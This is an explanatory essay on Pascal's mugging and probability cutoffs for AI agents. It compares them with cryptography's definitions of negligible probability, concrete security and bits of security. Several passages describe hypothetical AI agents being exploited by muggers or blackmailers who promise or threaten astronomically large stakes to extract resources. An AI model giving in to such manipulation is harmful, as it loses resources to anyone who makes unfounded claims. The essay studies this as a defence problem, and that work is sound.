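# Negligible probability in cryptography, and what it teaches about probability cutoffs for exploitable AI agents

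## What is a probability cutoff for, and why look to cryptography?

A probability cutoff is a rule for treating every possibility less likely than some fixed number as though it could not happen. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent weighs every outcome by its probability, so it will hand over real resources to anyone who promises a large enough reward, however unlikely they are to deliver it. Some decision theorists recommend a cutoff as a defence against this. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took an early interest in the problem, since a machine that computed its choices this way might lack the common sense to refuse such offers. The rule doesn't specify the number, however, and its defenders have not agreed on how to choose it. In cryptography, the study of how to protect information with secret keys, researchers have long treated certain probabilities as too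 small to matter, and they can usually explain why a given one is small enough.

### Expected utility and credence

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, has three components in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function gives each event a number from 0 to 1; when that number stands for the agent's own degree of belief, philosophers call it a credence. A rule then combines the two. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

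EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

A rational agent, on this theory, picks the action with the highest total.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen gives a simple example in an introductory essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*. One charity saves one person for certain. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or 10 lives in expectation, so the theory favours it even though it will most likely save nobody. For the same reason, the theory favours a charity with a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 people, also 10 in expectation, over the one that saves one person for certain. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

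The trouble depends on the agent having unbounded utility, meaning that its utility has no upper limit and someone can always describe a better outcome. Each outcome still has a finite value, unlike in Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument for belief in God, which relies on a reward of infinite value that outweighs everything else at any credence above zero.

### Pascal's mugging

The finite version of the Wager comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post by a writer on AI risk. A stranger demands five dollars. He says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

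The story is almost certainly false, but Yudkowsky's point was that an AI that sets its probabilities by simplicity may still be unable to dismiss it. He had in mind an AI using some workable approximation of Solomonoff induction, a method that halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that generates it. A very short program can generate 3^^^^3, so as a threat's description gets longer, its size can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. One can answer Pascal's original Wager by imagining a rival god for every god, so that the infinities cancel. Here the stakes are finite, and any slight imbalance between the tiny probabilities on either side, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would outweigh every other consideration in the AI's decision.

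A person would laugh at such a threat and walk on, but Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would, because it has nothing apart from its code to judge whether the result is sensible. He wondered whether people are safe because they ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and whether an AI without that instinct could be exploited. He offered no solution. One commenter under the post argued that an agent that gives in to such threats can be exploited by anyone willing to make unfounded claims with big enough numbers, and that other people would hear about it.

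*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into a promise and supplies figures. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values such days in proportion to their number, without limit, and the wallet is worth one of them to him, which Bostrom calls 1 util. Pascal's credence that the man has magic powers and will use them to keep his word is one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18. The expected gain is therefore 100 utils, and the wallet is worth only 1. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

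An AI agent can face the same problem. For example, a stranger asks the agent for 5 units of utility and promises 10^30 units in return. The agent assigns a probability of 10^-20 to the stranger keeping his promise. The expected return is 10^-20 × 10^30 = 10^10 units, far more than the 5 it would give up, so the agent accepts.

Behind all of these stories is one inequality. With p for the agent's credence and u for the promised value, an expected utility maximizer pays whenever

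p × u > price

or, put the other way round, whenever u is greater than the price divided by p. In the worked case any promise above 5 × 10^20 units will do. The credence belongs to the agent, but the stranger chooses u, and choosing a bigger one costs him nothing. To go from 10^30 to 10^300 he types one more zero, and the agent would then need a credence below 5 × 10^-300 to turn him down. He need not even guess. In Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a gang of muggers works the streets by asking each victim for his credence and then naming a sum that beats it. Pascal, told that he will lose his wallet again tomorrow, takes this as good news.

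### Why doubt alone does not stop the mugger

The obvious reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), a response to Bostrom, points out that Pascal reasons this way early in the dialogue. He gives the mugger a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance of returning two thousand times the contents. For the reply to work in general, the credence has to fall at least as fast as the promise rises, so that p × u never exceeds the price.

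The credence may not fall so fast. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post from 2010, argued that once the mugger claims magic powers, the question is whether he has them. If he does, he can supply 10^40 happy days as readily as 10^18, so the larger promise is not much less believable. That argument seems right but incomplete, because a liar also has more reason to promise a huge sum than a modest one. The problem is worse for an AI that gives more credence to simpler claims, because if a a promise can be described briefly, its credence stays above some minimum, however large the sum.

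The economist Robin Hanson proposed building the necessary fall into the starting probabilities. According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, he reasoned that at most about one person in 3^^^^3 can decide the fate of 3^^^^3 others, so the agent should divide its credence in any such story by a number of that order. This keeps p × u bounded, but almost no evidence could then persuade the agent that so much was at stake, even if it were true.

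Allowing for error in one's own estimates helps only a little. Russell supposes that half the muggers Pascal might meet deserve a credence of 10^-16 and half deserve 10^-20, and that Pascal cannot tell them apart. If a mugger strikes him as the more honest kind, he should cut his estimate roughly in half. An offer that looked worth 1.5 utils, for a wallet worth 1, then drops to about 0.75, and he should plan to refuse. Bostrom's offer of 100 drops to about 50, and he should still plan to accept. If the mugger strikes him as the less honest kind, he should multiply his estimate by about 5,000, which makes him more willing to accept. More elaborate assumptions change how large a promise must be for Pascal to accept it, but in Russell's models some finite promise is always large enough.

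A mathematical result suggests that the difficulty can arise without a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, with probabilities that do not fall faster than every computable function. It shows that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only when that function is bounded. Without a bound, the expected utility sums have no definite value, so the agent has nothing to maximize. The theorem covers only this kind of agent, and LessWrong warns against reading it as a proof that unbounded utility is always incoherent.

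One could put a ceiling on utility. If nothing can be worth more than 10^15 units to the agent, a credence of 10^-20 yields at most 10^-5 units, so the agent refuses the stranger who asks for 5. This works only if the ceiling is low enough. With a ceiling of 10^40, the agent in the worked case still hands over the 5, and Kosonen notes that a very high bound can leave verdicts that look just as fanatical.

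### The cutoff rule

A cutoff changes the probabilities rather than the utilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that agents should discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever utilities are attached to them. In the simplest form of the rule, which Kosonen sets out, the agent assumes that very improbable outcomes will not happen, then maximizes expected utility over the rest.

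If the cutoff θ is 10^-12, the agent treats its 10^-20 credence in the stranger's promise as zero. Paying then has an expected gain of 0 × 10^30 = 0 units and costs 5, so the agent refuses. It would also refuse if the stranger promised 10^300 or 3^^^^3 units. To get paid, he must raise the agent's credence to 10^-12, and promising more does not obviously help him do that. If he succeeds, any promise above 5 × 10^12 units will work, as it would without a cutoff.

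The idea is about three centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who described the St. Petersburg game in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, and twice as much for each further toss. Each possible ending adds 1 to the expected value (a half times 2, a quarter times 4), and since the number of tosses has no limit, the total is infinite. With θ at 10^-12, an agent that checks each ending separately ignores everything from the fortieth toss onward and values the game at about 39 units. Somebody could pay that price, but it depends on the choice of θ, and a cutoff a thousand times smaller would add about 10 units.

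The choice of cutoff therefore matters, as a slightly different mugging shows. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A blackmailer claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI gives him a tiny amount of resources. The paper suggests that a credence of 10^-12 in the threat would be enough to make the AI hand over the resources. The cutoff θ in the worked case is also 10^-12, and the rule drops only probabilities below θ, so it would not protect this AI.

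Apart from answering objections to having any cutoff, a defender of cutoffs therefore needs to explain where θ comes from. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a forum post from October 2025, found comparatively little discussion of principled thresholds and collected what there was. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has suggested that it may be permissible to ignore chances below roughly one in a billion, because the agent is already unsure how much value the world contains. The writer Kaj Sotala would ignore an event if the agent should expect to encounter it less than once in a lifetime. These reasons are largely unrelated, and neither reason involves the other party to the deal, who is trying to take the agent's money and may try again.

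### The cryptographer's setting

In the basic setting of cryptography, two parties share a secret key, which they use to scramble and unscramble their messages. An attacker intercepts the scrambled messages and wants to find the key. Cryptographers assume that he may be clever and well equipped, but that his money, machines and time are limited.

The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. One bit allows two keys, two bits allow four, and n bits allow 2^n. If the owners chose their key at random, an attacker who guesses once is right with probability 2^-n, which is never zero, however long the key. The attacker can always try one key after another until something works, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

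Ten bits equal about three decimal places, since 2^10 is 1,024. This makes it easy to compare cryptographic figures with philosophical ones. The last column below is calculated for a machine that tests a million keys per second.

| Key length | Chance that one guess is right | As a power of ten | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2^-20 | about 10^-6 | about 1 second |
| 40 bits | 2^-40 | about 9 × 10^-13 | about 13 days |
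| 80 bits | 2^-80 | about 8 × 10^-25 | about 40 billion years |
| 128 bits | 2^-128 | about 3 × 10^-39 | about 10^25 years |

A million keys per second is slow, and purpose-built hardware can try every 40-bit key in seconds. But a machine a trillion times faster than the one in the table would still need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

The cutoff of 10^-12 is almost exactly at the 40-bit line. That seems tiny as the chance that a stranger's wild promise is true, but as the chance of guessing a secret key in one try, it gives no protection against an attacker who can make a trillion guesses on their own computer. Whether 10^-12 is small enough depends on how many tries there are and how much effort each one takes, and cryptographers are expected to account for both when they call a number small enough. The mugger can make his promise a billion times larger with no extra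 effort, and he may be able to repeat it to as many agents as will listen. Cryptographers justify their cutoffs by how much effort an attack takes and how far an attacker can scale it up. Can anyone justify a cutoff for an AI agent in the same way?

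## What does "negligible" mean in cryptography?

Cryptography textbooks define "negligible" by how fast an attacker's chance of success shrinks as the designer strengthens the system. The term applies to a function rather than a single probability, so the definition doesn't provide a numerical cutoff. It does account for an attacker who tries repeatedly, which a figure such as 10^-12 alone does not.

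### The definition

The function's input is the security parameter, n, a number that the designer raises to make attacks harder. Often it is the length of the key in bits. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, compare it to a dial: higher settings resist stronger attackers, but the keys get longer and encryption gets slower. They call a function f negligible if, for every constant c greater than zero, there is some point n₀ after which f(n) always stays below 1/n^c. In symbols:

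∀c > 0 ∃n₀ ∀n ≥ n₀ : |f(n)| < 1/n^c

The order of the quantifiers matters. The power c is chosen first, however large, and the point n₀ from which f stays below 1/n^c can depend on c. For f(n) = 2^-n and c = 10, n₀ = 59 works. At n = 50 the function is still too large, since 2^-50 is about 9 × 10^-16 and 1/50^10 is about 10^-17. For c = 100, n₀ must be about 1,000. If a single n₀ had to work for every c, f would have to equal zero from that point on. No scheme with a finite key could meet that standard, because an attacker always has a nonzero chance of guessing the key.

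Boneh and Shoup list 2^-n, 2^-√n and n^-log n as negligible, and n^-100 as not negligible. Each can be read as the chance of guessing a key in one try, which is 2^-g for a key of g bits. Since 1/n^c equals 2^-(c log n), with logarithms to base 2, the chance is negligible exactly when, for every constant c, g is larger than c log n once n is large enough.

- A key of n bits does this, and so does a key of √n bits, though more slowly.
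- A key of (log n)² bits gives n^-log n. It is longer than c log n bits as soon as log n is greater than c, so it also qualifies.
- A key of 100 log n bits gives n^-100. It fails when the sceptic names c = 100, because it never becomes longer than 100 log n.

### Why the line is drawn at polynomials

The definition of "negligible" is paired with a limit on the attacker's computing time. Informally, Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for 10 years as a possible upper limit for a determined and wealthy attacker. Formally, they follow the theory of computation and let the attacker use randomness and run for any time up to some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n^20. This polynomial limit has the advantage of not depending on the details of any particular model of computation. But they warn that the formal definitions capture the intuitive ideas "only very crudely."

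The security parameter is useful to a designer because exponentials grow so much faster than polynomials. MathWiki's online lesson *The negligible, the noticeable and the overwhelming* illustrates this with two algorithms that sometimes fail. The first fails half the time but reports its failures, so its user can run it again, and the chance that 90 runs all fail is 2^-90. The second fails with probability 1/k after k steps, so reaching 2^-90 takes 2^90 steps, more than anyone could wait for. Even if its failure rate were 1/k², it would need 2^45 steps.

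Polynomials also make the arithmetic of repeated attacks come out neatly. Suppose an attacker makes p(n) tries, each with a chance of at most f(n), where f is negligible and p(n) is at most n^d for large n. The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances, so he succeeds at least once with probability at most p(n) × f(n). For any c, apply the definition of negligible to the power c + d. Then, for all large enough n,

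p(n) × f(n) < n^d × 1/n^(c+d) = 1/n^c

Since c could be anything, p × f is negligible too. The tries need not be independent.

The sum of two negligible functions is also negligible, so a cryptographer can add up the chances of different attacks succeeding. In one of MathWiki's exercises, an attacker may guess a master key once and a second key as often as he likes. If each guess has a negligible chance of being right and he runs in polynomial time, his overall chance of success is still negligible.

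An attack that succeeds with probability n^-100 can become likely to succeed if it is repeated polynomially many times. If the key has 100 log n bits, for example, there are n^100 possible keys, and an attacker can test them all in polynomial time. The formal theory therefore counts the scheme as broken. This explains the cutoff, but MathWiki still calls it "somewhat arbitrary" to say that n^-80 matters while negligible functions do not, and defends the choice mainly by how well such functions behave under these operations.

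The guarantee covers only polynomial multipliers. If the multiplier is exponential, it can fail, since 2^-n times 2^n is 1 for every n. This is a problem for applying the reasoning to Pascal's mugging, because a mugger can promise 10^n units by typing a 1 and n zeros. Even if credence in his promise fell as fast as 2^-n, which is negligible in the cryptographer's sense, the expected value of his offer would still grow without limit as n increased.

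### Where the notion came from

The idea took shape in the early 1980s, when researchers were trying to define secure encryption. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message to a recipient, but only the recipient can decrypt it. If each message has only one encryption, an eavesdropper can check guesses by encrypting them. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) gives the example of a message that must be a number from 0 to 10. The eavesdropper encrypts all eleven numbers and sees which result matches the intercepted ciphertext.

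Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed that the sender toss coins while encrypting, so that each message has many possible encryptions. An eavesdropper who guesses a single random bit will still be right half the time, so they measured security by his advantage, which is how much better he does than blind guessing. They showed that nobody could gain a "non negligible" advantage if a certain problem in number theory was hard.

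In that paper "non negligible" described a positive real number, not a function. The size of the advantage mattered because the proof turned an eavesdropper with advantage a into a method for solving the number problem in time polynomial in 1/a. An advantage of 1% would therefore give a practical method, while an advantage of 2^-100 might give one too slow to be useful.

Two years later, *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) made the threshold depend explicitly on a security parameter, k. It modelled attackers as circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and measured computational effort by circuit size. An attacker can tell two messages apart if its response to their encryptions differs with probability greater than 1/P(k), where P is a polynomial. The system is secure only if the smallest circuit that can find such a pair of messages grows faster than any polynomial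 in k.

Yao (1982), in *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*, approached the problem from information theory and asked what a feasible computation can extract from a message. In Sloan's version of his test, Alice wants to tell Bob a series of messages using as few bits as possible. The encryption is secure if Bob's having the encrypted messages doesn't reduce the number of bits she needs, apart from an error that vanishes faster than n^-c for every positive c. That error is a negligible function, though it isn't called one. Sloan found that Yao's definition and the two proposed by Goldwasser and Micali were not equivalent as first stated, but he proved them equivalent after minor technical changes. This is decent evidence that the early researchers were trying to define the same idea.

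They did not always put the quantifiers in the same order, though. Trilling (1985), in *Some Implications of Complexity Theory on Pseudo-Random Bit Generation*, describes a test by Manuel Blum and Micali for programs that stretch a few random bits into many random-looking ones. An attacker who has seen the bits so far must have a chance below 1/2 + 1/Q(k) of predicting the next one, for every polynomial Q and all sufficiently large k. How large k must be can differ between attackers. Trilling also gives Yao's definition of a weak one-way function, which is easy to compute but at least somewhat hard to reverse. In that definition, a single polynomial Q must work for all attackers, and each attacker must fail on at least a fraction 1/Q(k) of inputs once k is large enough.

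### One bound for each attacker, or one for all?

Bellare addressed this question of order in *A note on negligible functions* (1997, published in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2002). A security definition covers a collection of functions, one for each possible attacker, that give the attacker's chance of success at each n. The definition could require only that every function in the collection be negligible. Or it could require a single negligible function δ such that every attacker's chance eventually falls below δ and stays there. Bellare proved the two requirements equivalent, although the second looks stronger.

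The equivalence holds when the collection of attackers is countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Attackers that are computer programs can be numbered this way because each program is a finite string of symbols. To build δ, we pick a point N₁ after which attacker 1's success probability stays below 1/n, then a later point N₂ after which those of attackers 1 and 2 both stay below 1/n², and in general a point N_k after which those of the first k attackers all stay below 1/n^k. Between N_k and N_(k+1), we set δ(n) to 1/n^k. This δ is negligible because it eventually drops below any fixed power, and the success probability of attacker i stays below it from N_i onwards.

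Without some such condition, the result can fail. It fails for the collection of all negligible functions, because for any proposed bound δ, the function δ(n) + 2^-n is also negligible and always larger than δ(n). A single bound does exist for attackers in the form of circuits if each attacker's chance of success is negligible, even though there are uncountably many such attackers, since each may use an unrelated circuit for each n. For each size limit n, n², n³ and so on, we can take the best success rate that any circuit within the limit achieves. The best circuits for a given limit themselves form an attacker, so these best rates are negligible too. There is only one best-rate function per limit, so there are countably many, and the construction works as before.

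Bellare concluded that, roughly speaking, any cryptographic scheme has a specific security level, not just a separate one against each attacker. This makes the theory tidier but is weaker than it may sound, because different attackers' success probabilities can fall below δ at different values of n. Suppose attacker number i always wins up to n = i and wins with probability 2^-n after that. A single negligible function covers all of these attackers in Bellare's sense, but at any n the designer picks, infinitely many of them still win every time.

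### What happens at a fixed n

A designer must choose one value of n to deploy a system, and the definition does not limit the attacker's chance of success at that value. The table compares the four guessing probabilities at n = 128. The last column gives the value of n from which each probability stays below 1/n^100.

| Key length in bits | Chance of one guess | Negligible? | Value at n = 128 | Stays below 1/n^100 from |
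|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2^-n | Yes | 2^-128 | about 1,000 |
| √n | 2^-√n | Yes | about 2^-11 | about 4.9 million |
| (log n)² | n^-log n | Yes | 2^-49 | about 10^30 |
| 100 log n | n^-100 | No | 2^-700 | never |

At this setting, the only function that fails the test gives by far the smallest probability. No machine could search through 2^700 keys, even though the formal theory counts that search as efficient. A chance of about 2^-11 is roughly one in 2,500, and a laptop could try that many keys immediately. The 49-bit key is not much better, since hardware that tries every 40-bit key in five seconds would finish in about 43 minutes.

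The definition also sets no limit on how large n₀ can be. Suppose an attacker breaks a scheme with certainty for every n up to one million, and with probability 2^-n after that. The attacker's chance of success is still negligible, because the defender can always choose an n₀ above one million. Yet the scheme would not protect anyone using a 128-bit key, or even a 100,000-bit key.

For the same reason, a single probability is neither negligible nor non-negligible in this sense. The number 2^-128 is the value at n = 128 of countless functions, some negligible and some not, and changing a function at one value of n never changes whether it is negligible. A cutoff such as θ = 10^-12, treated as a function with the same value for every n, is not negligible, because 1/n drops below 10^-12 once n passes a trillion. Every other constant above zero fails in the same way, so the only cutoff that meets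 the definition is zero, which would not rule out any positive probability. The definition also doesn't apply to an agent's credence of 10^-20 in a stranger's promise, because that credence has no parameter n that could be increased.

Cryptographers know about this limitation. Fuller (2016), in the lecture notes *CSE 5852*, points out that "polynomial time" is also meaningless unless running time is a function of some parameter. He presents the usual convention of polynomial-time attackers and negligible success but says he is not arguing that it is the right one. He tells students that designers of any real deployment must instead use concrete security, which means bounding the chance that an attacker with a stated running time succeeds.

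## How does a definition about limits become a number such as 2^-128?

Concrete security replaces the limit with a numerical bound. Cryptographers fix the key length and the attacker's running time T, then claim that no attacker can win a precisely defined game within time T with probability above ε. The unknown n₀ does not matter because the claim is about the key length the designer will use.

In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, the full version of a 1997 paper, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) applied the approach to encryption with a shared secret key. For each scheme, they looked for the largest advantage any attacker could gain within set limits on his running time, the number of messages he can have encrypted, and their total length. They kept these limits separate because an attacker can usually compute on his own machine more easily than he can get messages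 encrypted under the victim's key.

One of the schemes was cipher block chaining, a popular way to encrypt a long message with a cipher that handles one short block at a time. Even if the cipher is perfect, an attacker who sees m encrypted blocks can gain an advantage of roughly m²/2^l, where l is the block length in bits. The Data Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher at the time, has 64-bit blocks, so the bound reaches 1 at 2^32 blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, and gives no guarantee beyond that point. With 128-bit blocks, the bound at 2^32 blocks is 2^-64. Both figures are values of the same kind of negligible function, so nobody could have found the 34-gigabyte limit from the asymptotic theory alone.

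### What 2^-128 is the probability of

A single guess at a random 128-bit key is right with probability 2^-128. An attacker who can make more guesses has a better chance of breaking the system. With 2^80 different guesses, the attacker finds the key with probability 2^80 × 2^-128 = 2^-48, or about one in 280 trillion. Galbraith's *Security levels in cryptography* quotes a textbook by Katz and Lindell that calls T = 2^80 and ε = 2^-48 a prudent choice, where T is the attacker's amount of work and ε is the chance of success. Galbraith himself thinks that designers choose 128 bits to guard against attackers with a small chance of success, and that nobody really worries about an attacker who performs 2^128 operations.

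2^-128 is best read as the probability of success per guess. An attacker who makes 2^80 guesses succeeds with probability of about 2^-48, or 3.6 × 10^-15, and this is the number to compare with a cutoff such as θ = 10^-12. It is much closer than 2^-128 to the cutoffs that philosophers discuss. But it means little unless the number of guesses is stated with it, and a cutoff on credences has no such second number.

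### Bits of security

Cryptographers often compress T and ε into one figure. In a search problem, where the attacker must find something such as a key or a forged signature, the bits of security are

log₂(T/ε)

for whichever attacker makes this smallest. An attacker on a 128-bit key might guess k of the bits and try every combination of the others. He needs up to 2^(128-k) steps and succeeds with probability 2^-k, so the ratio is 2^128 whatever k he picks.

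The ratio T/ε is also the total time needed to run the attack 1/ε times. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability ε, the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Galbraith points out that this reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because an attack that is certain to succeed in time T may not have a faster version that succeeds with probability ε in time T × ε.

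The security of elliptic-curve cryptography depends on how hard it is to recover a secret number from an element of a group, a set whose elements can be combined by a fixed rule. A standard attack, Pollard's rho, generates random-looking elements until two match. Each new element can match any earlier one, so the chance of success at first grows with the square of the number of steps. For a group of r elements, it is about 1 - e^(-T²/2r) after T steps. A group of 2^256 elements and a 128-bit key both count as having about 128 bits of security, but an attacker who stops early is much less likely to succeed against the group than against the key.

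| Steps | Chance of finding a 128-bit key | Chance of success against a group of 2^256 elements |
|---|---|---|
| 2^40 | 2^-88 | 2^-177 |
| 2^80 | 2^-48 | 2^-97 |
| 2^100 | 2^-28 | 2^-57 |
| 2^128 | 1 | about 0.39 |

Galbraith concludes that a group of roughly 2^206 elements would be enough to limit an attacker with 2^80 steps to a 2^-48 chance of success. He calls this opinion controversial.

The formula can also expose a weakly justified threshold. In quantum key distribution, two parties agree on a key by exchanging quantum signals, and the resulting key is slightly non-uniform. Fischlin and Gkoumas, in *Bit Security of Quantum Key Search*, observe that researchers in that field tend to accept a deviation of around 10^-10, or 2^-33. In the worst case, the whole deviation is concentrated on one key, and an attacker who guesses that key is right with probability about 2^-33. A nominally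 256-bit key then has about 33 bits of security. Fischlin and Gkoumas do not find the 10^-10 figure well motivated for such keys and think it may be too optimistic.

### Why the formula misleads for distinguishing problems

Many security goals require that an attacker be unable to tell two things apart. For example, an attacker might see a string and have to decide whether it came from real coin tosses or from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer random-looking string. The attacker's advantage, a, is again the measure of success, and here it is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one. The obvious step is to replace ε with a and compute log₂(T/a).

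Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, recounts a well-known difficulty with this formula. Against any generator with an n-bit seed, a simple test runs in time proportional to n and has an advantage of around 2^(-n/2). By the formula, a generator with a 128-bit seed could therefore never have much more than 64 bits of security, even if the best way to find the seed were to try all 2^128 possibilities.

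A slight bias towards the right answer is hard to use. If a coin favours heads by a small edge a, N tosses produce about aN surplus heads, but chance alone produces a surplus or deficit of about √N. The edge becomes detectable only when N exceeds about 1/a². An advantage of 2^-64 therefore takes around 2^128 repetitions to become useful, which suggests using log₂(T/a²) instead. According to Lee, cryptographers often did this without a satisfactory explanation.

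Squaring fails in a different case. Consider two attackers, each of whom spends one unit of time per attempt:

- The guesser always answers, and is right slightly more often than wrong, with an edge of 2^-40.
- The abstainer answers with probability 2^-40 and is then always right. Otherwise he says "don't know".

Both attackers have a = 2^-40, so either formula gives them the same score. But the abstainer is far more dangerous, because he can get an answer he trusts by repeating his attack about 2^40 times, whereas the guesser needs about 2^80 repetitions before the bias in his answers is distinguishable from chance.

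In 2018 Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a measure that separates them. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu (2024), in *Bit Security*, write it as

advantage = (right - wrong)² / (right + wrong)

where "right" and "wrong" are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, and abstaining counts as neither. The bits of security are then log₂ of T divided by this advantage, again for the attacker who makes the result smallest.

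| Attacker | Right | Wrong | log₂(T/a) | log₂(T/a²) | Micciancio-Walter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 1/2 + 2^-41 | 1/2 - 2^-41 | 40 bits | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| Abstainer | 2^-40 | 0 | 40 bits | 80 bits | 40 bits |

The guesser's probabilities of being right and wrong add up to 1, so the measure is the square of his edge, 2^-80. For the abstainer it is (2^-40)² / 2^-40 = 2^-40. If the abstainer tossed a coin whenever he had no answer, his probabilities would match the guesser's. He would lose 40 bits, because he would be discarding his knowledge of which answers to trust.

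Micciancio and Schultz-Wu also found that an attacker with unlimited computing power should abstain unless one explanation of what he sees is more likely than the other by a certain factor. That factor is between 1 and 3, depending on how reliable his answers are overall.

### Rival definitions

The Micciancio-Walter formula gives sensible results, but it's harder to say what it measures. In *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, Watanabe and Yasunaga thought that sensible results did not by themselves justify a definition, since nobody can check a scheme's security by experiment. They proposed that a game has λ bits of security if winning it with high probability, say 0.99, requires a total computation of 2^λ. An "inner" attacker plays the ordinary game, and an "outer" attacker runs the inner one many times and combines the answers.

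For search problems, this definition again gives log₂(T/ε), apart from a constant. For distinguishing problems, it gives log₂(T/a²) if the inner attacker gives each of his two answers reasonably often. An attacker who almost always gives the same answer, and switches only when he has good evidence, can do much better. He resembles the attacker who abstains, although abstaining is not an option under this definition.

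Watanabe and Yasunaga later argued that their definition and the earlier one always agree to within a constant number of bits. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu found a gap in the proof, which covered a version of the new definition that lets attackers abstain, while the original version does not. They then proved the equivalence directly and more simply. They also showed that the obvious strategy of always naming the more likely explanation can overstate the bits of security by a factor of two, the same factor by which the guesser and the abstainer differ.

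Lee instead measures how much work it takes to show that an attacker has any advantage. An observer watches a series of wins and losses and must decide whether they come from the attacker or from a dummy that ignores everything it receives. The same definition covers both search and distinguishing problems. Lee objects that the two earlier definitions do not cover the standard game for forging digital signatures, and that they can assign different numbers to essentially the same game, depending on whether it is framed as a search or a decision.

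The dispute matters more to theorists than to someone choosing a key. All three definitions give about log₂(T/ε) for search problems and about log₂(T/a²) for attackers like the guesser, so a good cipher with a 128-bit key has about 128 bits of security under any of them. Lee's definition depends only on how often the attacker wins. The Micciancio-Walter measure also depends on how often he abstains, and Watanabe and Yasunaga's also depends on how his answers are distributed.

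### From an assumption to a guarantee

Cryptographers conjecture, but have not proved, that AES, the standard cipher, has 128 bits of security. They base this on intensive study of AES, which has found no attack that dramatically lowers that figure. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) describe how such a conjecture supports claims about larger systems. Their example is AES-CBC-MAC, which computes a short tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message.

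Suppose that an attacker is limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 message blocks. The conjecture about AES implies that his advantage in telling AES from a random shuffling of all possible blocks is at most 2^-21. A theorem by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway then bounds his advantage against the tags by adding a term for the number of blocks he sees, which here is (2^50)²/2^127 = 2^-27. The total is below 2^-20, or about one in a million. This bound is far larger than θ = 10^-12, but it holds against an attacker with enormous resources. The theorem is useful because cryptanalysts can't give hundreds of AES-based systems the attention they have given AES, so a direct conjecture that AES-CBC-MAC is secure would be less well tested.

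A theorem of this kind usually rests on a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack on the system into a solution of the underlying hard problem. If the attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, the reduction solves the problem in some time T′ with some probability ε′. Cryptographers call the reduction tight if T′/ε′ is about the same as T/ε. If it is larger, the proof loses something. For example, suppose that the hard problem has 128 bits of security and the reduction loses a factor of 2^30:

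T/ε ≥ 2^128 / 2^30 = 2^98

The proof then guarantees only 98 bits. A designer who wants a 128-bit guarantee has to start from a 158-bit problem, which usually means longer keys and slower encryption. Bellare and colleagues write that inefficient reductions cause a loss "in either assurance or running time." This loss makes no difference in the asymptotic theory, because at n = 128 a factor of 2^30 is only about n^4.3, and a negligible function multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

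Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued for years that cryptographers don't take these losses seriously enough. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) says that standards bodies generally ignore the losses when recommending key sizes. *Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) makes the same complaint about leading researchers.

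Koblitz and Menezes give the example of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a large n. An asymptotic theorem allows about log log n bits per squaring, and some authors concluded that 9 bits per squaring were safe when n is 768 bits long. Koblitz and Menezes put those sizes into the best concrete versions of the theorem. One version guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, so it guaranteed nothing. For a theorem that supports lattice-based encryption, a leading candidate for resisting quantum computers, they report a loss of 2^504 at reasonable parameter sizes.

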